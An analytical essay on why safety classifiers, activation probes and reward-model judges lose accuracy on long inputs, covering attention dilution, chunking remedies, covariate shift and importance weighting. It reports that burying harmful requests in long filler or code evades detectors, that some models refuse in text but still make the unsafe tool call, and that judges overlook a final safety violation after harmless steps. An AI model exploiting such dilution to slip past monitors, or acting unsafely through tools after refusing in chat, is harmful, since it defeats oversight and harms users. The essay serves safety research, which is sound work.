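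In a cleaner test, the researchers left the text unchanged and took the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage, then multiplied their weights on it by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. Length and evidence share stayed the same, so attention does affect the verdict. The effect is modest, though, because these six classifiers caught about 79% of unsafe inputs at 256 words, and 6.4 points is roughly a fifth of the drop from that level on longer inputs.

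Most of these heads already gave extra attention to the unsafe passage in the base models, before classifier training. Training mainly strengthened them. At 32,768 words, the leading heads after training gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the leading heads in the base models. Fine-tuning on short text can evidently improve attention on long text, but not by enough.

### Two remedies that need no training

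Chunking splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classifies each separately and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe. Sharpening widens the gaps between scores in the selected heads by dividing the scores by a number below one, called a temperature. In the earlier calculation, a temperature of 0.5 would widen the gap from 8 to 16 and raise the relevant token's weight at 32,000 tokens from 8.5% to 99.6%.

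The researchers chose the best settings for each input length on one part of their data and tested them on the rest, plus four other test sets. They measured the detection rate on the two sets that contained only attacks, and F1, which also penalizes false alarms, on the other three. On average across six classifiers, chunking raised the score by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. On the main test set, F1 without a remedy fell from 82.7 at the shortest length to 40.2 at the longest, while F1 with chunking fell from 85.0 to 79.4.

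Chunking gives a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. An input of 32,768 words makes 128 pieces of 256 words, and if a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, it would flag 72% of harmless inputs that long. Results with the Wikipedia filler probably understate this problem, because the researchers had already removed any text that a panel of the same classifiers flagged. Still, chunking also raised F1 by 12 to 24 points with chat logs, code and Chinese text. More fundamentally, chunking can't catch harm that is apparent only when several pieces are read together.

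Chunking is the better remedy, but sharpening is more useful for identifying the cause because it leaves the input length unchanged. Chunking both shortens the input and raises the evidence share, so it should work under either explanation.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activations

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini offers similar evidence at far greater lengths. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations, in this case those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the long tests, the researchers inserted harmful requests into collections of source code. Harmless prompts made with the same method averaged over 900,000 tokens.

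A probe that used softmax attention to combine its evidence, trained only on short inputs, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. When the researchers instead took the probe's output from the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, it missed 3% of the long attacks, though it was still trained only on short inputs. Training the original probe on long inputs cut its misses to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much.

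The long attacks were the same in all three cases, so length alone can't have made them undetectable. The information needed to detect them was present, but averaging obscured it. Like chunking, though, taking a maximum can produce many false positives. One probe in the study caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

A different detector is a counterexample to dilution. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a method that compares a prompt's final activations with those of 100 labelled reference prompts, all short. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on prompts over 1,000 tokens.

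These prompts were not mostly harmless filler, since a separate text-comparison method could detect harm about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens. Replacing the short reference prompts with long ones raised AUROC to 0.72, almost the level for short prompts, and scoring the prompt at every 256th token raised it to 0.83. The mismatch in length therefore seems to have caused much of the failure. But long prompts in the dataset may also differ from short ones in style and subject, so the long references probably matched them in more than length.

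### Classifiers are not the models that respond

All of this evidence concerns systems whose only task is to detect harm. If dilution makes a classifier overlook the question about the neighbour's flat, the question gets through, whereas a chatbot that overlooks it gives no advice on breaking in. Dilution can therefore make a chatbot look safer, as it may have done when GPT-oss-20b missed requests hidden in a book.

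Dilution can make a chatbot less safe only if the model still follows the task but misses whatever would have led it to refuse. That might happen if the request is prominent but its harmful purpose is clear only from a sentence 50 pages earlier, or if the developer's safety instructions are a tiny part of the input. This explanation is plausible, but the classifier experiments don't test it.

### Losses that dilution can't explain

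In some experiments on general ability, models still respond but do worse, apparently because of length alone. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text between them. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still find the evidence, reciting 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%.

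The researchers then removed the distraction in two steps. When they replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, Llama and a Mistral model still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they masked the filler so the models could not attend to it, both still lost at least 7.9 points, although the softmax calculation predicts no loss because masked tokens have zero weight. Commercial models mostly lost less with blank spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, but a Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions.

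A year later, Liu (2026) challenged the masking result in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu asked small open models to find a four-digit code somewhere in the input. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost perfectly accurate. Masking the same text lowered its accuracy by 46 points. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never see in training, so the loss probably comes from the gap and not from length. Blank spaces aren't neutral filler either. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of blank spaces.

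Competing statements did hurt retrieval. When the filler had the same format as the evidence and some of it gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and above. Across five models and 126,473 trials, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, and the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. The relationship had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until attention on the evidence fell to about 35%, then failed quickly.

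These results fit the softmax account, but only if dilution depends on attention scores as well as token counts. Liu's question repeated the wording of the evidence almost exactly, which probably produced a large score gap. With a gap of 12, one token among 32,000 keeps 84% of the attention. A safety classifier has to detect anything dangerous and has no such wording to match, so its gaps may well be smaller. That could be why harmless filler did not impair Liu's model but made the classifiers lose half or more of their detections.

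Liu's challenge doesn't dispose of a length effect on reasoning. The comparison with visible text on multiple-choice questions stopped at about 4,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues also found losses of up to 20 points when the evidence sat right next to the question, after a long run of blank spaces. At least two other mechanisms could contribute:

- **Shorter reasoning:** *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distracting text cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer inputs cut it by half. Accuracy on mathematics suffered mainly on medium and hard problems. If a model checks requests against a safety policy as it reasons, it might check less thoroughly too, but the experiments did not cover safety.
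- **Flatter internal signals:** *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) shows that the outputs of attention in Llama-3.2-1B vary less from one input to another as inputs get longer. Later layers that learned from short inputs then receive signals unlike those in training.

### Length as a stand-in for evidence share

Section one's simple comparison of risks assumed that inputs of a given length have the same distribution in training and in use. Dilution gives a specific reason to doubt that. If the loss depends on the evidence share s as well as on length, then the average loss at length l in the training data is

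r_p(l) = E[ r(l, s) ], with s drawn from p(s | l)

and the average in use, r_q(l), has s drawn from q(s | l) instead. The two can differ widely at the same length. Imagine a model that responds unsafely to 5% of 32,000-token inputs when the evidence share is high and 40% when it is low. If nine in ten long training inputs have a high share, its average loss on them is 8.5%. If nine in ten long inputs in use have a low share, its loss there is 36.5%.

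This could easily happen with the long jailbreaks and source code contrasted in section one. Nearly every paragraph of a jailbreak may serve the attack, while one harmful line in a code repository is a tiny part of the input. Even matching the share of harmful text might not be enough, because a few paragraphs that compete closely with the evidence can matter more than thousands of tokens of neutral text.

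Length should still be treated as one of the covariates. The classifiers lost 18 points when passages were repeated, even though repetition didn't dilute the evidence, and long reference prompts recovered most of the loss in Ronchetti's detector. Datasets usually report length but not evidence share, because length is easy to count, while measuring evidence share requires someone to mark which parts of each input matter. An experiment could separate the two in models that respond to users by varying length at a fixed evidence share and varying the share at a fixed length, with the same harmful requests throughout. None of the studies of such models described so far did both.

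## Is this covariate shift in the strict sense?

It is, provided that x stands for the whole input and the developer's safety policy doesn't change. That is enough for the definition, but the mathematical tools for covariate shift need more, and long inputs often don't meet their requirements. Four conditions matter:

- **Fixed rule:** the same input has the same correct response in training and in use.
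- **Equally reliable labels:** training labels follow the rule as closely on long inputs as on short ones.
- **Coverage:** the source distribution gives some probability to every input that can occur in use.
- **Stable mix:** inputs of a given length are alike in training and in use, so p(x | l) = q(x | l).

Only the fixed rule is part of the definition.

### What counts as the input?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What's the most of this medicine I can take in a day?" If that is the whole conversation, the correct response gives the dose on the label and warns against exceeding it. If the person had said forty messages earlier that they intended to harm themselves, the correct response is to withhold the dose, talk about the danger and point them to help.

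If x is the whole conversation, these are two different inputs with two different correct responses, and one policy covers both. The rule is fixed by definition. But if x is only the final message, a single input has two correct responses. Write u for the final message and c for everything before it:

p(y | u) = Σ_c p(y | u, c) p(c | u)

The policy determines p(y | u, c), but p(c | u) depends on who uses the product and for how long. Suppose a disclosure comes before one dose question in 1,000 in training and one in 50 in use. A model that sees only the final message, u, does best in training by always giving the dose, which is wrong 0.1% of the time in training and 2% of the time in use. The policy hasn't changed, but p(y | u) has, so this isn't covariate shift for this model.

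Developers make this reduction whenever they label messages one at a time or run a filter that reads only the latest message. A model that receives the whole conversation can do much the same if it places almost no attention on the disclosure.

Earlier text can matter a great deal in medical conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* scored the same health conversations with and without the user's accumulated health profile, and the safety judgements changed. The two scoring prompts also differed slightly, so the profile may not explain the whole change. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on medication questions from users who had said they planned to treat themselves. Of the conversations that began with a strictly safe response, 61.4% later turned unsafe. The models also ranked differently when judged on the whole conversation instead of the first response.

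Even when x is the whole input, the rule for which response is correct stays fixed only as long as the developer's policy does. In 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to make explicit that they should pay closer attention to indirect signs of self-harm. If a developer changes which response counts as correct, a model trained on examples labelled under the old policy learns the old rule for inputs of every length.

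### Are labels as reliable on long inputs?

A model learns from the recorded label, which may differ from the correct response. Let ε(x) be the probability that the label for input x is wrong. If ε(x) is below one half for every input, the most common label is still correct, and a model that learns to choose it can recover the true rule from enough data. If ε(x) is above one half for some kind of long input, the model learns the wrong rule for those inputs. Errors that mostly go in one direction are therefore more dangerous than scattered ones.

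In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call label corruption "output noise" and treat it as the opposite of covariate shift, because the labels change while the inputs stay the same. Safety data with long inputs could have both problems.

Labels are noisy even on short inputs. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of its language-model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. The question here is whether the noise increases with length.

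The evidence for human raters is indirect. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowdworkers to rate replies in 40 conversations about films, showing them none, some or all of the earlier conversation. When raters saw the full conversation instead of none, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), rose from 0.53 to 0.70 on relevance but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on usefulness. Raters with no context also gave more favourable ratings, probably because they had no grounds for criticism. A rater who sees only the dose question could easily rate a reply too favourably for the same reason.

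Those conversations were only about 150 words long. In *Calpric* (2020), crowdworkers labelled privacy policies either whole or in short segments. Whole policies took about four times as long per label, and workers agreed less on them, often because they marked different passages. They also tended to choose passages that a keyword search would find. If safety annotators did the same with a 300-page document, they would miss harm expressed in ordinary words. Neither study measured safety labels.

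### Reward models and automated judges

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible for people to annotate long inputs at scale, so reward models and other automated judges have to do it. They built Long-RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses to an input of up to 128,000 tokens. In a first trial of four judges on two tasks, accuracy was high on inputs below 1,000 tokens but fell below chance (50%) at 4,000.

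Their fuller results are more mixed. The table also includes scores on RewardBench, an older test with short inputs.

| Judge | Safety, short inputs | Safety, long inputs | All tasks at 4,000 tokens | All tasks at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 37.9% | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8% | 66.4% | 74.9% | 36.5% |
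| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 87.8% | 32.5% | 65.4% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long training | 87.7% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 73.9% |

All five do worse on the long safety pairs, but the two safety tests use different cases, so length may not be the only reason. The rise for Gemini and Qwen2.5 also suggests that the longest cases are easier in some other way. A score of 0.8% is too low to come from guessing between two options, and Tang and colleagues attribute scores below chance largely to answers in the wrong format, which count as errors. A developer would discard an unreadable verdict, but a readable wrong one would go into the training data.

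*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict when the two options were swapped. Most became markedly inconsistent past 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B's consistency collapsed at 64,000 and 128,000.

The most worrying evidence for safety comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which judges compared pairs of agent logs. In long logs, the judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end if a series of harmless, successful steps came before it. This error always favours the unsafe response, so it could teach a model that a good record excuses a bad final action. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern but don't report how often it occurred.

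They also found that accuracy held up below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, but safety cases can't have caused that drop, because the longest safety logs had about 11,000 tokens and even two together would fall short of 32,000. On the 51 safety pairs, GPT-5 was right 84.8% of the time, while the open reward models that output a single score were close to chance.

Newer judges do better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested recent models on Long-RewardBench. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.5% for GPT-5.6, from 79.7% to 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 72.9% to 58.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5. There were only 59 cases at 4,000 tokens and 41 at 32,000, so even Haiku's drop could be due to chance. The strongest judges probably lose little accuracy up to 32,000 tokens, but these results combine all tasks, and only nine cases were at 64,000 tokens.

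Tang and colleagues also have a way to avoid judging long inputs directly. They select the relevant passages, have a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, then restore the rest of the text and keep the verdict. This method produced part of the training data behind the table's last row. It works only if the removed text doesn't affect what the correct response is. If the selection step dropped the disclosure of self-harm as irrelevant to a question about medicine, the long example would have a confident but wrong label.

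### What a length cap leaves out

If a developer limits training inputs to 8,000 tokens, p(l) is zero for every greater length, and drawing more examples from the same source won't change that. The typical coding-agent call is far longer than 8,000 tokens, so it lies outside the source distribution.

This is still covariate shift, because the definition doesn't require the two distributions to overlap. But no training example shows the correct response to any input above the cap. The rule is the same there only because the developer intends its policy to apply to those inputs. Importance weighting can't help, because the weights divide by the training density, which is zero above the cap.

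The answer also depends on how the developer enforces the cap. Dropping long conversations leaves the remaining labels intact, but cutting off their oldest messages may remove the disclosure and keep the dose question. If annotators labelled the full conversation, training on the shortened example would teach the model to treat an ordinary question about medicine as a crisis.

Safety training data can lack certain kinds of input as well as certain lengths. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for teaching good behaviour was ordinary chat with no tool use. It now thinks gaps in its safety training were largely responsible for the model's bad behaviour in a test of agents. Adding longer chats would not have filled a gap like this if they also lacked tool use.

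### Long inputs differ in more than length

An importance weight, the target probability of an input divided by its source probability, splits into two factors:

q(x) / p(x) = [q(l) / p(l)] × [q(x | l) / p(x | l)]

If the mix of inputs at each length is stable, the second factor is 1 and a developer needs to know only the two length distributions. But the mix may not be stable. At the same length, the share of text that bears on the safety decision can differ, as discussed in the previous section, and so can the task, the number of turns and the proportion of harmful requests.

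Length and task are closely linked in Wang and colleagues' data. Preferred safety logs average 1,219 tokens, while preferred logs for hard planning tasks with several turns average 6,523. If a reward model were trained on these pairs, most of its safety examples would be short, and it would learn about long logs mainly from planning and error recovery.

The proportion of harmful requests matters because a model can learn to treat length as a warning sign. Suppose half of the long inputs in training are attacks, but only one in 1,000 is in deployment. If some phrase is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless inputs, a long input containing it has a 95% chance of being an attack in training but only a 2% chance in deployment. A model that relied on the phrase would refuse many harmless requests. The rule that gives the correct response to each whole input is the same in both settings,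 but the phrase no longer reliably indicates an attack.

Agent logs also include tool use, which can weaken refusals even when length stays the same. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' refusals in chat with their behaviour when they could call a tool. Models sometimes refused a request in text but still made the unsafe call, and in some cases this gap between text and action reached 66% of the requests refused in chat. Researchers who compare short chats with long agent runs could easily mistake the effect of tools for an effect of length.

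More turns can also help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the odds that a response acknowledged the danger rose by 62% roughly every two turns, and acknowledgement became more likely as users disclosed more risk factors. Evidence of risk accumulated as these conversations went on, whereas irrelevant padding dilutes it.

### Which failure breaks which tool

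| What goes wrong | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changes | The developer revises its self-harm policy | Importance weights, which correct only for changed inputs, and domain adaptation bounds if no single model suits both rules |
| Labels are worse on long inputs | Judges overlook a violation at the end of a log | Any training on those labels, and giving long examples more weight also gives their errors more weight |
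| The source lacks long inputs | An 8,000-token cap | Importance weights, so the developer has to rely on length generalization |
| The mix differs at the same length | Long jailbreaks in training, source code in use | Weights based on length alone, and predictions from average safety rates at each length |

These failures can occur together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues consider validation data from the target distribution essential when the inputs and the rule may both have changed in unknown ways. Here, that would mean real long inputs with carefully checked labels.

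### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization is an older idea that describes much of the same problem without the statistics. It is one of two explanations Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave in *Jailbroken* for why prompts could still get past the refusals of models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 after extensive safety training. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it can understand and carry out some requests that its safety training never prepared it to refuse. Wei et al. concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warned that making models larger could widen the gap.

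Covariate shift describes the data, and a model that fails under it may refuse too much, comply too much or produce nonsense. Mismatched generalization is the narrower claim that a model's ability carries over to new inputs but its safety doesn't, so we would expect the model to comply competently with harmful requests. If this applies to length, the most dangerous inputs are those at lengths where the model still works well but its refusals have weakened. Padded agent tasks often don't fit this pattern, because two of the four models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested lost much of their ability as well.

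The idea fits some other changes of setting better. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals learned in text don't always carry over when a model controls a robot. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that the nature of safety itself may be part of the reason for such failures. They trained agents, including a language model doing customer-management tasks, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks.

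Their proof concerns a simple control problem in which the agent must steer a system despite disturbances. It shows that, in many cases, a small change in the task can require a larger change in the best safe behaviour than in the best behaviour without safety requirements. A learner then needs more examples to fill in the gaps between the tasks it has seen. If the same were true of length, learning to behave safely would require denser coverage of long inputs than learning the ability itself. However, their experiments varied only the task, not the input length.

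Safety training sometimes carries over to new situations. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on its authority also respected them in new tasks and under new wordings. It was trained with one overall allowance, but it also committed fewer violations when each account had a separate allowance. It used new permissions when it received them, so it had not simply become more timid.

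## Can importance weighting make up for scarce long examples?

Importance weighting can only partly make up for scarce long examples. It makes each long training example count for more, so that the training set matches the balance of lengths in the inputs the model receives in use. But a hundred long examples still provide only a hundred examples' worth of information about long inputs. The weights can also lose their effect on large networks that train for long enough. For safety fine-tuning, the method is probably better suited to estimating a model's safety rate in use than to raising it.

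### From target risk to a weighted average

The goal is to estimate R(f; q), the average loss in use, from examples drawn from the training distribution p. Let r(x) be the expected loss on input x. Under covariate shift it is the same in training and in use, so

R(f; q) = Σ_x q(x) r(x) = Σ_x p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · r(x) = E_p[ w(x) L(f(x), y) ], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The first step is the definition of risk. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which works only where p(x) is above zero. The third reads the sum as an average over training inputs. A developer with n training examples can therefore estimate the risk in use as

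R̂_w(f) = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) L(f(x_i), y_i)

For a fixed model and known weights, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many training samples.

Calculating w(x) for a whole text is impractical because it requires the probability of that exact text under both distributions. But if the mix of inputs at each length is the same in training and in use, w(x) reduces to q(l) / p(l), as the previous section showed. We can then estimate the weights from two histograms of lengths, one from the training set and one from usage logs, without anyone reading or labeling users' conversations.

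If the mix isn't stable, the length-weighted estimate will be wrong however many examples there are. The error is Σ_l q(l) [r_p(l) − r_q(l)], where r_p(l) and r_q(l) are the average losses at length l in training and in use. In the earlier hypothetical case, the loss on 32,000-token inputs was 8.5% in training and 36.5% in use. If such inputs made up a fifth of use, the weighted estimate would be 5.6 points too low.

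### A worked example with four length bands

The shares in this table are invented.

| Input length | Share of training | Share in use | Weight | Weight without the last band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 22.2 |
| Over 100,000 | 0% | 10% | undefined | none |

The last band has no training examples, so its weight would be 10% divided by zero, and weighting can't correct for that tenth of the inputs in use. The final column leaves out that band and rescales the other three, whose shares in use become 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%.

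With 10,000 training examples, 100 fall in the third band. They make up 1% of the examples and carry 22% of the total weight, so one of them counts as much as 45 short ones. The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight. Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 63,900, so n_eff is about 1,560. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) expresses the same quantity as a fraction of n. If that fraction is one half, a weighted estimate is about as precise as a plain average of n/2 examples from the target distribution.

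The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't account for where the model fails. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1%, 10% and 50% of inputs in the three bands. Its failure rate would be 2.3% on the training mix and 14.9% in use. With 9,000, 900 and 100 examples in the bands, the weighted estimate of that 14.9% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. About 940 examples drawn directly from use would give the same precision. When failures are concentrated in the long band, which is the case a developer would be checking for, the effective sample size of 1,560 therefore overstates the precision of the estimate.

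### How heavy weights inflate the variance

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show exactly what determines the spread of the weights:

E_p[w] = 1  and  Var_p(w) = d₂(q‖p) − 1, where d₂(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x)² / p(x)

The quantity d₂ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far apart two distributions are. d₂ equals 1 when p and q are identical and grows quickly when q gives substantial probability to inputs that are rare under p. In the three-band example, d₂ is 6.39, and the long band contributes 77% of that. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that n_eff approaches n / d₂ as the sample grows.

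The same quantity limits how well the weighted average can estimate risk. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, and M as the largest weight, Cortes and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f; q) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 d₂(q‖p) ln(1/δ) / n )

In the example, with δ = 0.05, the true risk is at most 6.6 points above the weighted estimate. With 10,000 examples drawn from use, the margin would be 2.5 points. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the set of candidate models includes one that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability the estimate for at least one model is off by at least √((d₂ − 1) / 4n). A tighter proof therefore couldn't remove the dependence on d₂.

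One of their cases closely resembles the length problem. Both distributions are bell curves with the same centre, but the target is ten times as wide as the source. A source sample therefore contains very few points far from the centre, and these get enormous weights and dominate the result. In a related two-dimensional test, a classifier trained with weights still had an error close to 50% after 5,000 examples when the source was 0.3 times as wide as the target, but it learned quickly when the source was 0.75 times as wide. The theory predicts this difference, because the variance of the weights is finite only when the ratio of the widths is above about 0.71.

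Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features to the weights never raises the large-sample effective sample size, so using more information than length increases the variance or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Weights based on length, task and number of turns would correct more of the mismatch than weights based on length alone, but with fewer effective examples.

A good summary of the input can reduce this problem. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn a short numerical summary of each input and calculate the weights from it. This averages out differences irrelevant to the label, such as the programming language of some harmless code around a request. Across six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared. The method requires a summary that contains everything the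 input reveals about the correct label. Length isn't such a summary, because knowing that an input has 20,000 tokens doesn't settle whether to refuse it. Length weights depend instead on the separate assumption of a stable mix.

### Flattened, clipped and self-normalized weights

Several methods reduce the variance by accepting some bias. Kimura and Hino describe two of them. Flattened weights raise w to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. Relative weights replace the denominator with a blend of the two distributions:

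w_rel(x) = q(x) / [ (1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x) ]

These weights can never exceed 1/λ. They are defined even where p(x) is zero, although there are no training examples there to apply them to. A third method, clipping, lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit.

This table applies the methods to the invented example, dividing by the total weight in each case. The true failure rate is 14.9%.

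| Weights | Long examples' share of total weight | Effective sample size | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 7,270 | 5.5% |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 8.9% | 4,240 | 8.3% |
| Clipped at 10 | 11.4% | 3,140 | 10.0% |
| Full | 22.2% | 1,560 | 14.9% |

All three methods move the estimate back towards the training mix. If long inputs are riskier than short ones, this makes the estimate too optimistic, so full weights with an accurate margin of error are better for measuring safety. Full weights still need some caution, because Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which several versions of the weighted estimate consistently fell below the true error.

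For training, the evidence on clipping is mixed. Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect until they capped the largest 1% of weights, which made results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. Weights from a length histogram are mostly genuine. However, *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a well-chosen limit on the weights can speed up learning for one family of regression methods.

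The best λ depends partly on the severity of the shift and the noise in the data, which a developer rarely knows in advance. Instead of choosing one value, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model at each of several values and average the predictions, using the data to decide how much each model counts. Their models are linear and quick to fit. Fine-tuning a large language model several times and running all the versions would take far more compute.

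Self-normalization divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. This makes the estimate slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Normalizing over the whole training set only rescales the loss, so the best-fitting model stays the same, but normalizing within each small batch does change it. In batches of 32, about 72% would have no long example. A batch with exactly one long example would give that example about half of the batch's weight. Averaged over all batches, the long band's share of the weight would fall from 22% to about 14%.

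### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Importance weighting matters most when a model can't fit all of its training data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate in one region or another, and the weights determine which. A large network may be able to fit every training example, in which case the weights have less effect.

Gogolashvili and colleagues make this precise for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both simple and very flexible models. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the best available approximation to the true rule, and the weights determine what counts as best. If the model can represent the true rule exactly, every choice of weights leads to the same function. Otherwise, the weights matter even for a very flexible model. A language model whose attention spreads too thinly at extreme lengths might be unable to represent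 the true rule exactly, though nobody has shown this for safety.

Another reason comes from the loss function. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability P that the model gives to the correct answer. An example with weight w pulls on the model's log-odds with strength w(1 − P). A short example with weight 1 at P = 90% pulls with strength 0.1, and a long example with 45 times the weight has the same pull at P = 99.8%. The weight makes the model more confident about the long example, but the model classifies both correctly.

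For a well-learned example, the loss is close to exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct answer wins. Then

w · exp(−m) = exp( −(m − ln w) )

A weight of 45 therefore acts like subtracting ln 45, or 3.8, from the margin. If the network can fit all the data, margins keep growing as training continues, so this fixed amount matters less and less.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simple argument for the end result in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 45 is the same as putting 45 copies of it in the training set. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Extra copies don't change that boundary, because it depends on where the examples lie, not on how many copies there are.

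### What Byrd and Lipton found

Byrd and Lipton ran the best-known experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure used majority votes over nine runs, which would raise agreement, but the weighting evidently made very little difference.

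The result held when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could still fit the wrong labels. This matters for safety data, where annotators often disagree. Once a network has memorized a disputed label, that example adds little to the loss, whatever its weight.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect. It stops the margins from growing without limit, so the handicap never becomes negligible. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty, since the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting unrelated to the two distributions. Stopping training early has the same drawback.

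These experiments weighted images by class, whereas length weights depend on the input. They therefore tested a change in class proportions rather than covariate shift. The argument about margins applies to any fixed weights, so length weighting probably has the same problem, but the experiments are only indirect evidence of that.

### Later theory and a repeat of the experiments

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, bounded weights don't change which classifier training converges to. They do change the path to it, and convergence is very slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The weights may therefore still affect the result of any realistic training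 run. Xu and colleagues also argue that larger weights on hard examples speed up learning. If long inputs are harder, extra weight on them might help for this reason alone.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reaches the pessimistic conclusion in its title (ERM is ordinary training on the unweighted average). Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. They attribute the failure of reweighting to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls off as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. A weight on this loss acts like a change of scale in the margin, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow.

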